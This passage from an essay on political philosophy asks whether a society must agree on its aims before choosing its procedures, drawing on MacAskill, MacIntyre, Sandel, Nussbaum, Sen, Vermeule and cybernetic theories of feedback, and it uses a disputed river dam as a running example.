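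MacAskill rejects utopianism for much the same reasons as Popper. Every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. Unlike Popper, though, he thinks piecemeal reform isn't enough, because many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need a way to rank them. For example, they might have to choose between developing AI quickly to cure diseases and going more slowly to become wiser and safer.

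A reader of MacAskill's essay asked when the two approaches would lead to different decisions. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill answered that someone aiming for viatopia might accept a delay in curing diseases to avoid locking in a bad future. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that the piecemeal approach still gives no way to tell which problem is more important.

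This isn't quite fair to Popper, who told governments to start with the greatest evils and allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal society in mind. But Popper's method works best when people can see an evil and check whether a reform has reduced it. They can't do that with a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet and could happen only once.

### Would everyone want the same goods?

MacAskill needs a way to recognise when a society is in a better position. He borrows from Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests there are also "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the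 ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures open and encourage people to reflect on their values. It should arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the whole list provisional.

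Almost everyone in the valley would want to avoid war and catastrophe. Abundance is a little more controversial, since a resident who thinks the river is sacred may not want her neighbours to become rich enough to dam it. The conditions for steering are more controversial still. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that some religious believers would find it abhorrent even to consider an alternative to their faith. They would think that a society that encourages everyone to reflect is siding against them.

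Wei Dai, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. To arrange debates so that better arguments win, someone has to know what makes an argument better. Estlund and Peter ran into the same difficulty. Wei Dai thinks settling what makes an argument better would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

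David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The answer probably depends on the item. People have plenty of evidence that wars and epidemics ruin most plans, so they can recognise those dangers without knowing the best future, but they have much less evidence about which kinds of debate lead to wisdom. Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention concentration of power. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he strongly favours distributing power, because any single ruler would probably have mistaken values and would be less likely to reflect on them. That view is reasonable, but some people who worry about catastrophe would prefer a few powerful actors in charge, so distributed power isn't something everyone wants regardless of the future they are aiming for.

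Agreement on the less controversial goods may not last either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people with different views agree about goods like health and wealth partly because these goods serve so many purposes. Some people think a good life is full of pleasure, and others think it is one in which a person gets what she wants, but both groups want to cure diseases. If a society becomes rich and capable enough to give people exactly the lives that one theory recommends, the two groups will ask for very different things. The first might choose undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. So a society can use societal primary goods to decide what to do first, but its members may still disagree later, when they have far more power to act on their disagreements.

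### Fixing the method early

MacAskill wants to keep options open but also wants structures that are hard to overturn. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where about 40 people debated for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. He thinks people can lock in a method that itself avoids lock-in. For example, a constitution can protect free debate and allow amendments, rather than give one family absolute power forever.

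The difference is real, but the same constitution shows that a method can also lock in values. The delegates decided whose interests would be hardest to override, even though they didn't need to agree on what America was for. The amendment clause barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. It also prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, which still gives a resident of a small state far more influence there than a resident of a large one.

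MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the general point, writing that outcomes can vary greatly depending on the decision procedure, and that a majority might ban things that it values little but a minority values highly. Timing can also matter, because many people who bargain while poor will be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of, but if they bargain when they are very rich, they may want as much as they can get and be much harder to satisfy. Whoever chooses the procedure and the date therefore has some influence over the outcome.

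### Would reflection bring people together?

All this would matter less if people who reflected carefully ended up agreeing. Many people now agree about slavery and votes for women, where their ancestors didn't, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence that reflection will bring more agreement. People naturally approve of the changes that led to their own values. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and argued for themselves, which chickens on factory farms can't do.

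They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and that their views could move much further apart as they do more. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres can't end up more than 20 metres apart, but if each walks 100 miles, they could end up 200 miles apart.

The essay's main argument is that widespread convergence on the right values, by people motivated to act on them, "looks unlikely" whether or not there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If there is one, it might strike most people as very strange, and they could learn it without wanting to act on it, or avoid learning it. If there isn't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences were best.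 MacAskill is less definite in the interview with 80,000 Hours, where he says that large parts of humanity might converge or that all eight billion people might end up with different views.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best, so by their standard people would need to agree on many details. The residents of the valley need to agree on much less. After five years of spring floods, they might find that hardly anyone still wanted the dam, even if they continued to disagree about everything else. Reflection can settle some disputes without settling all of them, and Dewey and Lindblom may have needed no more than that.

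MacAskill puts more hope in compromise. If groups care mostly about different things, they can trade, and each can get most of what it wants. Trade works less well for people who care about the same thing in incompatible ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Either of them could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper. Bargaining also allows people to make threats, and carrying out a few of them could destroy much of the value that trade creates.

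The gorge's defenders might accept a dam on a tributary they care less about in return for a promise to leave the gorge alone. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the result of a bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what happens if they fail to agree. The farmers will have to offer a lot if the gorge stays wild when talks fail, while the gorge's defenders will have to offer a lot if the authority then builds the dam.

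## Fifth position: a society needs an account of human purposes first

Defenders of the first four positions all relied on some view of what is good. Hampshire considered some practices unjust everywhere, Estlund named six disasters to avoid, Hayek wanted a person picked at random to have the best possible chances, and Dewey appealed to growth. People who hold the fifth position think this is unavoidable, because anyone who designs a procedure or judges its results already has some idea of what human life and society are for. They conclude that a society should work that idea out first and state it openly.

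People who hold this position differ over how much the account has to state. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought people needed to share an account of the good life as a whole. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks a constitution can start from a list of ten human capabilities.

### MacIntyre on moral words without a standard

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that if a watch keeps bad time and is too heavy to carry, it follows that it is a bad watch, because we know what watches are for. He thought Aristotle and his medieval followers had reasoned about people in the same way. They believed that human beings had a purpose, and that people could get from the way they were to the way they could be by following moral rules. Anyone who doubted a rule could ask whether following it helped people do this.

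Enlightenment philosophers dropped the idea of a human purpose but kept most of the moral rules. They tried to justify the rules by appealing to reason, feeling or usefulness, and MacIntyre thought they had all failed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* recounts his comparison of modern morality to science in a society where mobs have wrecked the laboratories and burned the books. Later generations try to revive science from torn pages and half-remembered theories. They talk as scientists once did, but they have no agreed way to settle a dispute.

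MacIntyre thought modern arguments about justice were like this. Rawls wanted institutions that favour the worst-off, while the American philosopher Robert Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly. Each reasons well from his own premises, but neither can show that the other's premises are wrong. Waldron treated such disagreement as permanent and looked for a fair way to decide, whereas MacIntyre thought it showed that people had lost a shared account of human purposes.

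Without a shared standard, MacIntyre argued, people can use moral words only to express their preferences and to influence other people's feelings. Emotivism is the theory that this is all moral judgements ever do. MacIntyre thought it was false but that people now behaved as if it were true. If he was right, Hampshire's rule of hearing the other side achieves little, because neither side can say anything the other would count as a reason. Thinking alone does not help a resident of the valley who is unsure what she values either, since she has no standard for choosing one way of life over another.

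Endless disagreement is weak evidence for this position. The encyclopedia's best example is abortion, on which American opinion has barely moved since the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*. But since the Enlightenment most people have changed their minds about slavery and votes for women, which is hard to explain if moral argument no longer works. Europeans also fought long wars over religion when nearly all of them had a Christian account of what human life was for.

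### The manager's silence about ends

MacIntyre's typical modern character is the manager, who "treats ends as given, as outside his scope", in words that the website For Work / Against Work quotes. The manager sticks to facts and methods because people can agree about those. An engineer at the valley's authority will happily compare two dams by cost per megawatt but regards the question of whether the valley should have a dam as somebody else's business. (Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, similarly contrasted "know-how" with "know-what", and the philosopher Hans Jonas doubted that feedback could supply the second.)

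MacIntyre objected that managers get results largely by manipulating people into compliance, so their effectiveness isn't morally neutral. He also argued that they lack the knowledge they claim. As Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* explains, he thought they had no reliable laws of human behaviour to apply. Gaus reached a similar conclusion about governments but, unlike MacIntyre, took it as a reason to give up on common purposes.

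Sinnicks (2018) argues in *Leadership After Virtue* that the picture of the value-free manager is out of date, but that the charismatic leaders who have since come into fashion fit the charge of manipulation even better, because they work on people's emotions. MacIntyre later praised the administrators of the early BBC, who gave programme makers the space and money to pursue ends they had made their own. That suggests his real objection was to managers who serve no shared end, and that he could accept the authority's engineers if the residents had agreed on what the river was for.

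Hans Blokland applies the complaint to whole political systems in *Modernization and its Political Consequences*. He thinks people in modern societies look ever harder for efficient means and think less about goals. Blokland argues that Lindblom's method of small, negotiated changes makes this worse because it produces compromises that follow no plan. Citizens who share no idea of a good society then can't form a majority to change direction, and they feel powerless. A supporter of Lindblom's method could reply that a majority with a plan would leave the losing side feeling powerless instead.

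### Sandel on the person who chooses

The American philosopher Michael Sandel accepts that modern societies are diverse, but denies that their governments can be neutral about what is good. *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* (Sandel, 1997) describes a public philosophy in which government takes no side between moral and religious views and protects each person's right to choose. He thinks this philosophy came to dominate American law and politics after the Second World War.

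His first objection is that this philosophy depends on a disputable picture of a person. In another lecture, Sandel described this picture as a self "unencumbered by moral or communal ties it has not chosen". But many people think they were born with obligations to a family, a faith or a place, and that these obligations are part of who they are. In 1985 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let people who observed a Sabbath take that day off work. The Court objected that the law was unfair to workers who had other reasons for wanting a day off at the weekend. Sandel thinks the Court treated keeping the Sabbath as a choice like any other, when believers see it as a duty.

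Sandel had also argued that Rawls needed a richer picture of the person than his theory allowed. Rawls's difference principle treats people's natural talents as something like common property. According to a review in Partisan Review (1984), Sandel asked what could entitle a group of separate individuals to share out one another's talents. He thought they would first have to belong to a community whose members already owed each other something.

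Rawls later answered that he was describing citizens for political purposes only. A woman can regard her faith as inseparable from who she is and still think the government shouldn't enforce it, partly because she might lose it one day and would want to keep her rights. This is a good answer about the self, but it doesn't settle the Sabbath case, where a court must still decide whether a religious duty should count for more than a wish to spend Saturdays with one's children.

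Sandel's second objection is that free choice isn't the only kind of freedom. In an older tradition he calls republican, people are free when they share in governing themselves. To do this well they need to know about public affairs and feel that they belong to the community, so the government has to care about their character. Sandel's best example is the law against monopolies. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, wanted to break up big companies because he thought a nation of small shopkeepers would make better citizens than a nation of clerks. He also wanted to let the makers of Gillette razors fix the retail price, so that chain stores couldn't undercut the local druggist. By around 1940 the government's chief enforcer of these laws, Thurman Arnold, was defending them on the ground that they kept down the price of goods such as pork chops.

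On this view, it also matters that a dam might make the valley's residents richer but leave most of them working for one power company and less willing to argue with it at a public meeting. Nobody has raised this concern so far. Glaser also thought democracy depended on citizens' attitudes, but he believed a government could do little to create them.

The danger is that officials will decide who is virtuous. In the discussion after his lecture, Sandel conceded that Americans had used republican arguments to deny the vote to women, immigrants and the poor, claiming that they lacked the necessary virtues. He thinks the tradition can do without such exclusions, and points to Horace Mann, who argued in the 1830s that if everybody was going to vote, everybody needed a good school. But Sandel accepts that the more people a government tries to make into good citizens, the greater the risk of coercion.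 Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, warns that Sandel relies on liberal principles while attacking them. Sandel will need some of those principles if he wants to say that the excluded groups had a right to vote whatever anyone thought of their character.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum looks for an account of human purposes that people of different religions and ways of life can share. She builds on the work of the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who argued that governments should judge how people are doing by their "capabilities", meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Income is a poor guide because a person in a wheelchair needs more money than others to get around equally well. Satisfaction is also a poor guide because people who have always been badly treated often learn to want little.

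Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that this is too vague until somebody says which capabilities matter most. Her own list has ten:

1. life of a normal length
2. bodily health, including food and shelter
3. bodily integrity, including safety from assault
4. senses, imagination and thought
5. emotions, including attachments to other people
6. practical reason, or being able to form and examine one's own idea of a good life
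7. affiliation, or being able to live with others and have their respect
8. other species, or being able to live in relation to animals, plants and nature
9. play
10. control over one's environment, both political and material

A society that leaves any citizen below some threshold on any of these is not fully just, however rich it is, and it can't make up for neglecting one by providing more of another.

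Nussbaum's main argument for a list is that freedoms conflict. Rich people's freedom to give large sums to politicians makes other people's votes worth less, and a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. A government that promises to increase freedom in general hasn't said whose freedom it will restrict. Sen once told her that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. She replies that some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust in themselves.

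A government also can't find out which freedoms matter by asking people what they would pay. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and some citizens would pay almost nothing for their vote, but Nussbaum thinks the vote is a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet isn't. This is a problem for settling the valley's future by survey or auction, even if the surveys are much better than the ones Gregory and colleagues criticised.

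She designed the list to be acceptable to people who disagree about the good life. It is short and open to revision, and each country can work out the details for itself. It also requires governments to give people opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics and would object to compulsory voting, but they can agree that citizens should have the right to vote.

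In the valley, the list would rule out taking away the upstream villagers' votes, or flooding their homes and leaving them without shelter. It wouldn't settle whether to build the dam, because the farmers can appeal to control over their material environment, the gorge's defenders can appeal to living in relation to nature, and Nussbaum says that both matter.

### Sen's reply

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, objects to one final list that theorists draw up without public discussion, though he has nothing against lists and often makes them. People need different lists for different purposes, so a list for measuring hunger will leave out much that belongs in a list of human rights. Priorities also change with circumstances. In 1947 it was reasonable for India to concentrate on basic schooling and health, but access to the internet later became important. People also learn from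 argument, as when feminist economists drew attention to the freedom not to have a fixed role in the family, which a list closed earlier would have left out.

People also have to decide how much each capability counts. Sen thinks no fixed order works in every case, because food should come before shelter when people are starving, but shelter may come first when they are well fed and sleeping in the cold.

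Sen's most important point for the fifth position is that we can't use capabilities to judge whether a process is fair. With equal care, women tend to live longer than men. If all that mattered was giving everyone the same chance of a long life, doctors should give men more attention than women with the same illness. Sen thinks this would plainly be unfair to the women. So even a perfect account of what people should be able to do and be would not replace rules about how to treat them.

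Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Nussbaum accepts that her list can change, and Sen calls it "extremely useful" for setting out minimal rights. In the later book *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum explains that their two versions of the approach serve different purposes. Hers is a theory of basic justice, and she deliberately doesn't use it to give a full assessment of how well a society is doing, even to compare societies.

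Nussbaum is right about criticism. A woman who says that her country wrongs her by keeping girls out of school is making a definite claim, and she may be right even if the public discussion has gone against her. Sen has made many such claims himself, so he can hardly deny this. He is right that turning a list into a policy requires weights, and that the weights depend on circumstances, which is one reason to leave them to people who know the circumstances. But public reasoning isn't free of values. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen assumes that deliberation is valuable before any deliberation has shown that it is. If a country decided after long discussion to stop discussing such things, Sen would have to say it had made a mistake, and he would need a reason that didn't come from the discussion.

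### A partial list in use

The best-known list of this kind is much shorter than Nussbaum's. In 1989 the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen to help him design a rival to national income as a measure of progress. The United Nations published the result, the Human Development Index, the following year. Sen describes it as a "very minimal listing of capabilities" that people could calculate from available statistics.

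The Human Development Index covers a long life, education and a decent standard of living. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and the index is the cube root of their product. Under the scales that the UN set in 2014, a life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 scores 1, so a country with a life expectancy of 75 scores 55/65, or about 0.85. The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 a person and is logarithmic, so an extra $1,000 raises the score more in a poor country than in a rich one. If the same country has an income of $20,000 a person, it scores about 0.80 on income. With an education score of 0.72, its index is about 0.79.

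The list is useful because it is definite. A government can't dismiss a poor score for schooling by pointing to economic growth, since schooling counts separately. But the formula also weighs the items against one another. If life expectancy in this country fell from 75 to 70 while income rose from $20,000 to about $34,000, its index would stay the same. Nussbaum would say that a country that let this happen had failed its citizens. Sen would want people to debate openly how much extra income should make up for lost years of life, and probably few of those who read the rankings know that the formula already sets an amount.

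The index also leaves out political freedom and nature. A dam that raised incomes would raise the valley's score even if it flooded the gorge and the residents had no say in building it. These omissions are acceptable in a rough measure for comparing countries, but not in one used to decide whether to build the dam.

### Vermeule and the postliberals

Some recent critics of procedure want government to promote a much fuller idea of the good. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in the essay *Beyond Originalism* (2020) and the book *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022) that officials and judges should interpret the US Constitution in light of the common good. He draws on Roman law and Thomas Aquinas, and his examples of the common good include peace, justice and abundance. Because a community enjoys these goods together, he doesn't think officials can find them by adding up what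 individuals want. Legislators and government agencies have to turn such general principles into specific rules, and he thinks courts should usually defer to them when they do so reasonably.

Vermeule is one of several writers, often called postliberals, who think liberal neutrality has damaged families, communities and religion. Their dispute with other American conservatives became prominent in 2019, when the journalist Sohrab Ahmari attacked the writer David French for relying on neutral procedures. The American Mind's *Our Constitutional Order Prioritizes Justice, Not Procedure* sides with Ahmari, arguing that jury trials and due process grew out of a particular culture and won't survive if that culture decays, so conservatives should use political power to restore it. It adds that the American founders put substance before procedure, citing James Madison's statement that every constitution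 should aim to find rulers with the wisdom and virtue to pursue the common good.

The claim about culture is plausible, and Glaser and Sandel would accept some version of it. Madison is less helpful, because he later says in the same essay that republics find such rulers through elections.

Andy Smarick of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defends procedure against the postliberals in *In Defense of Proceduralism*. He says an official can't tell from slogans such as "Support the family" whether to vote for state-run child care, a ban on gambling or a universal basic income. Nussbaum made the same complaint about freedom. Smarick prefers rules of thumb, such as leaving decisions to the people closest to a problem, changing things gradually and following the text of the law. He also thinks that anyone who overrides voters in the name of the common good must be very sure what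 it is, and that conservatives used to distrust such people.

Smarick's objection to vagueness applies to Vermeule's position in the valley case. Abundance might favour the dam while justice to the villagers might forbid it, so much would depend on who had the power to decide what the common good required. But Smarick's procedures are hardly neutral, since they include capitalism and a limited role for government in the economy. He says they matter mainly because they help people achieve good results, and that they work only if citizens put effort into them. He and the postliberals agree on more of the ends than their rhetoric suggests, and much of their quarrel is about whom to trust with power.

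### Who chooses the account?

Nussbaum puts freedom of speech beyond negotiation, while Vermeule wrote in his 2020 essay that government should be able to judge the moral worth of public speech. No government can follow both. If a society must have an account of human purposes before it can choose its procedures, it still needs a way to choose the account, whether by vote, by decree or by leaving it to philosophers. All these accounts therefore face the same difficulty, that the society would have to use a procedure before it had the account that was supposed to justify one. Waldron made the same kind of argument against choosing procedures by their results.

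This is a particular problem for MacIntyre, because he says that modern people have no shared standard for settling moral arguments. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he argued that one tradition of thought can still defeat another if its followers solve problems that the other's followers recognise but can't solve, and explain why the others couldn't. This happens in science, but it can take centuries, and the valley's authority has to set next year's water releases. MacIntyre advised building small communities whose members share an account of the good life. The valley may contain several of these, such as a farming cooperative and a monastery, and they all depend on the same river.

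Nussbaum replies that a short list can win wide agreement, so nobody has to impose it. Cohen's reply to Hampshire, that agreement need not stop at procedure, supports her view. But a list becomes less useful as it becomes easier to accept. For example, almost everyone can support bodily health as a goal of government. Nussbaum leaves each country to decide how much health care that goal requires, and much of the disagreement recurs in that decision.

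She also separates whether a principle is justified from who may put it into effect. She thinks Gandhi and Martin Luther King were right before most people agreed with them. But she doesn't conclude that outsiders may force a country to adopt her list, and she accepts military or economic sanctions only for the gravest crimes. This answers part of the objection. The need for a procedure shows that somebody has to decide, but the people who decide can still be wrong, and others can say so. It doesn't help a council that has to vote choose between Nussbaum's account and Vermeule's.

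The objection also applies to procedures, since anyone who defends majority voting has to appeal to some value, as Waldron and Estlund did. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe made a similar argument against theories of the US Constitution that were supposedly only about process. So the regress is not a reason to prefer procedure to substance.

In practice people start with some of each. The residents might vote to add Nussbaum's list to the valley's charter because nearly all of them already accept most of it. A later majority could still strike out the villagers' rights, but the villagers could use the list to explain why the vote was wrong, and their neighbours would have to respond or admit that they couldn't.

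## Whether feedback can work without a given target

Dewey hoped that people would learn what to want by acting and seeing what happened, and experimentalist governance is an attempt to organise this learning. Both rely on feedback, the use of information about results to adjust the next action. Cybernetics has a precise theory of feedback, in which correction requires a target. Anyone who wants a society to find its aims through feedback therefore has to show that the theory is incomplete or that a society differs from a machine in some important way.

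### The parts of a regulator

The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant gave one of the clearest accounts of what a regulator is. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish five sets of events, with an airport as one of their examples:

- **D**, the disturbances, such as snow or a mechanical emergency
- **R**, what the regulator does, which here means events in the control tower
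- **S**, events in the rest of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks
- **Z**, all the outcomes that could occur, good and bad
- **G**, the good outcomes within Z

The disturbances affect the system, and the regulator's response combines with the system's state to produce an outcome. A regulator is good if the outcome falls in G whatever the disturbance. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, D includes the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, and G is the set of outcomes in which the shot hits the bird. In the valley, D includes droughts and storms, R is how the authority sets the gates of the small reservoir, and Z includes every combination of wet or dry fields with a high or low river. The residents disagree about which combinations belong in G.

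Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose the valley can have nine kinds of year, from severe drought to severe flood, and the gates have three settings. Suppose also that with any one setting, each kind of year gives a different river level. Then each setting can produce a particular level in only one kind of year, so the three settings together can produce it in at most three. The river must therefore have at least three levels across the nine kinds of year. An authority that wanted the same level every year would need at least nine settings.

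Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, E is the outcome, and K is the variety the system absorbs without the regulator's help. In the example, K is zero, so the minimum V(E) is log 9 − log 3 = log 3, which means three levels. If a marsh absorbed enough water that each setting gave the same level in three kinds of year, three settings could be enough to keep the river level constant.

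Ashby argued from this law that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, though people often described his control as total. Gaus would have welcomed the thought that no single office has enough responses for a whole society. But Ashby also imagined a controller who tells a perfect regulator which outcome to aim for. Such a controller has complete control, whichever outcome they choose, and a dictator with capable officials may come close to this. Likewise, a river authority with more gate settings can more reliably water the fields or dry them out.

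Ashby said that he took G as given. He wrote that before anyone designs a regulator, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". A cat has to stay dry and a fish has to stay wet, and his theory was only about how they do it.

Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't remove the need to choose a target, although it measures a regulator's success without mentioning G. They call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. An authority that waters the fields every year scores 0, the best possible score, and one that waters them in nine years out of ten scores about 0.47. But an authority that leaves the fields dry every year also scores 0, so somebody still has to choose which constant outcome the authority should aim for.

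### The same reading, opposite corrections

In a dry spring, the valley's reservoir holds 30 million cubic metres, and the farmers will need 40 million in August. Another 10 million will flow in before then. If the water authority stores all of this inflow, the fields will have enough water, but the river below the reservoir will fall to 30 centimetres. If it releases all of the inflow, the river will stay at the 60 centimetres the fish need, but many of the fields will dry out. The authority is now releasing half, and the river gauge reads 45 centimetres.

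A simple feedback rule is to subtract the reading from the target, then open the gates further if the answer is positive and close them if it is negative. The anglers want the gauge to read 60, which gives 60 − 45 = 15, so the authority should open the gates further. Saving enough water for the farmers requires a reading of 30, which gives 30 − 45 = −15, so the authority should close them. More frequent or more accurate readings wouldn't help, because both sides already accept that the river is at 45 centimetres.

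Ashby allowed for targets with several conditions, so the authority could aim for watered fields and a river level of at least 60 centimetres. In a wet year it could achieve both, and the residents might not notice that they disagreed. In a dry year no gate setting would achieve both, and the authority would have to decide which condition to give up.

An economist might suggest putting a value on both the crops and the fish and choosing the gate setting with the highest total. *Regulation as the art of intuitive judgment* (2009) criticises this approach to environmental regulation for making a whole regulatory system serve a single purpose, maximising collective welfare. A single purpose would settle which way to move the gates, but residents who think the river is sacred reject that purpose, and the gauge readings give them no reason to change their minds.

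### Wiener's know-what and Jonas's torpedo

Wiener founded cybernetics but did not expect it to supply purposes. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he complained that Americans had been boasting of their "know-how" ever since they developed the atomic bomb. He thought they had much less "know-what", by which people decide what their purposes should be. He told a story about a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and was fascinated by its mechanism but had no particular interest in the music.

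But Wiener had also helped to blur the distinction. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), he, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes. One of their examples was a target-seeking torpedo, which uses signals from a ship to correct its course. They called this behaviour purposeful because it is directed at a final condition, reaching the ship.

Hans Jonas replied in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo's purpose belongs to the people who fire it. If it hits the ship, they get what they wanted, but the torpedo gains nothing. Jonas thought animals were different because they have to keep acting to stay alive. A machine still exists when someone switches it off, whereas an animal that stops taking in food and air soon dies, so what it senses matters to it. He added that nobody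 had ever proposed an emptier idea of society than the cyberneticians' picture of a communication network, because they left out what the information was about and why anyone would want it.

People still disagree about whether Jonas was right about machines. Ashby described the brain as something that genes produce for their own protection, and on that view an animal also serves an end it didn't choose. But only a narrower version of Jonas's point is needed here, which is that feedback toward a target can't show that the target is wrong. If the torpedo is heading for a friendly ship, its feedback corrects any deviation from that course, and smaller deviations make it hit that ship sooner. Nothing it measures could reveal the mistake. A river authority with the wrong target could likewise have excellent figures every year and not discover its mistake.

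### Ashby's machine that changes its behaviour

Ashby's homeostat, a machine he built in 1948, seems more promising. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top whose position affected the currents in the other units. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The units kept switching until all four magnets stayed near the centre. Together the units had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings. If Ashby reversed a connection, the machine could find a new combination that worked, though nobody had specified which one.

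Ashby's homeostat seemed to reorganise itself. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes a paper in which Ashby explains how a system's organisation can appear to change when some of its variables are step-functions, which stay fixed for a while and then jump. The homeostat's switches worked like this. But Ashby had chosen how far a magnet could swing before its switch moved, and the machine couldn't change that limit. Krippendorff's dictionary of cybernetics defines one sense of adaptation as stability of success in a changing environment, so a system needs a standard of success before it can adapt in this sense.

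Ashby thought the standard for an animal was survival. A kitten near a fire has to keep its temperature within limits, and it learns to sit at a comfortable distance. Natural selection set the limits, so nobody had to choose them. Perhaps a society could also do without a chosen aim, by changing its laws whenever hunger, disease or violence threatened its survival.

This would give it a reason to act on several of Estlund's disasters but, like Gaus's test for a dysfunctional society, wouldn't settle whether to build the dam. People would also have to agree on what has to survive. If the farmers drove out the villagers and prospered, the valley's government would survive but the village wouldn't. Sparta lasted for centuries while its citizens lived off the labour of the helots, whom they held in bondage. Its survival showed that the arrangement was stable, but the helots still suffered under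 it. People also sometimes risk their country's survival for something they value more, as when they go to war against a stronger invader rather than accept its rule.

Learning from threats to survival can also be too slow. Conant and Ashby describe regulation that waits for an error as primitive and inferior. A cow in a stream of ice-cold air starts to warm itself before its blood cools, because its skin senses the cold first. A society that wants to act this early has to decide in advance which changes would be bad.

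### Deutsch on governments that change their goals

The political scientist Karl Deutsch thought governments could do more than stay within fixed limits. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), he described "goal-changing feedback", in which a system responds to results by changing the internal arrangements that gave it its goal, and so acquires a new one. Powell's *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985) draws on the book to model the US Congress, and emphasises Deutsch's interest in whether governments can invent and carry out fundamentally new policies for new conditions.

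*Learning Capacity and Creativity in Politics* (1966) includes an example that Deutsch took from the historian Arnold Toynbee. The Athenians had a growing population and too little soil, so they turned to olive oil and long-distance trade. This was inventive, but it looks more like a change of means than of goals, since they had presumably wanted to feed themselves all along.

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, is a clearer example of a government changing its goal. The United States built it in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly to store water and generate electricity. The dam trapped sand that used to form beaches downstream in the Grand Canyon, so the beaches shrank. In 1992 Congress required the government to run the dam in a way that also protected the canyon, and in 1996 the operators released an artificial flood to rebuild the beaches.

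So results can lead a government to revise a target. But Congress didn't get the new target from measurements of sand. The law referred to the values for which the Grand Canyon became a national park in 1919. People minded that the beaches were shrinking because they already cared about the canyon. The measurements showed that two of the government's aims conflicted, and Congress then changed the balance between them.

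*A Political Vision for the Organic Model* (Hoffert, 1975) explains that Deutsch thought of a value, in its simplest form, as a repeated preference for one class of messages over others, and no system can operate without such preferences. A government that sets out to revise its goals therefore already pays more attention to some complaints than to others. Deutsch described power as, in a sense, "the ability to afford not to learn". If the farmers control the valley's authority, they can ignore the anglers for years.

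Deutsch also ranked purposes in four orders. The lowest is immediate satisfaction, followed by self-preservation and then preservation of the group. The highest is preserving the process of seeking purposes, even beyond the life of any particular group. A society can therefore give up any particular goal, as long as it will still be able to learn and form new goals afterwards.

This is a better aim for a society than survival. It gives the society in the valley a reason to keep listening to the villagers and not to flood the gorge while people are still working out what they think of it. But a society could be very good at learning and use what it learned to exploit its neighbours. And anyone who rejects Dewey's ideal of growth could reject this aim for the same reason.

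### Vickers on standards that keep moving

Geoffrey Vickers, a British lawyer and administrator, thought cybernetics had the wrong picture of what governments do. People reach a goal once and are done with it, but most of life consists of maintaining relationships. A couple can marry in an afternoon, but then they have to stay on good terms for decades. Similarly, the valley's authority will never finish dealing with the river, because every year it has to keep the farmers, the fish and the power company in some tolerable relation to each other.

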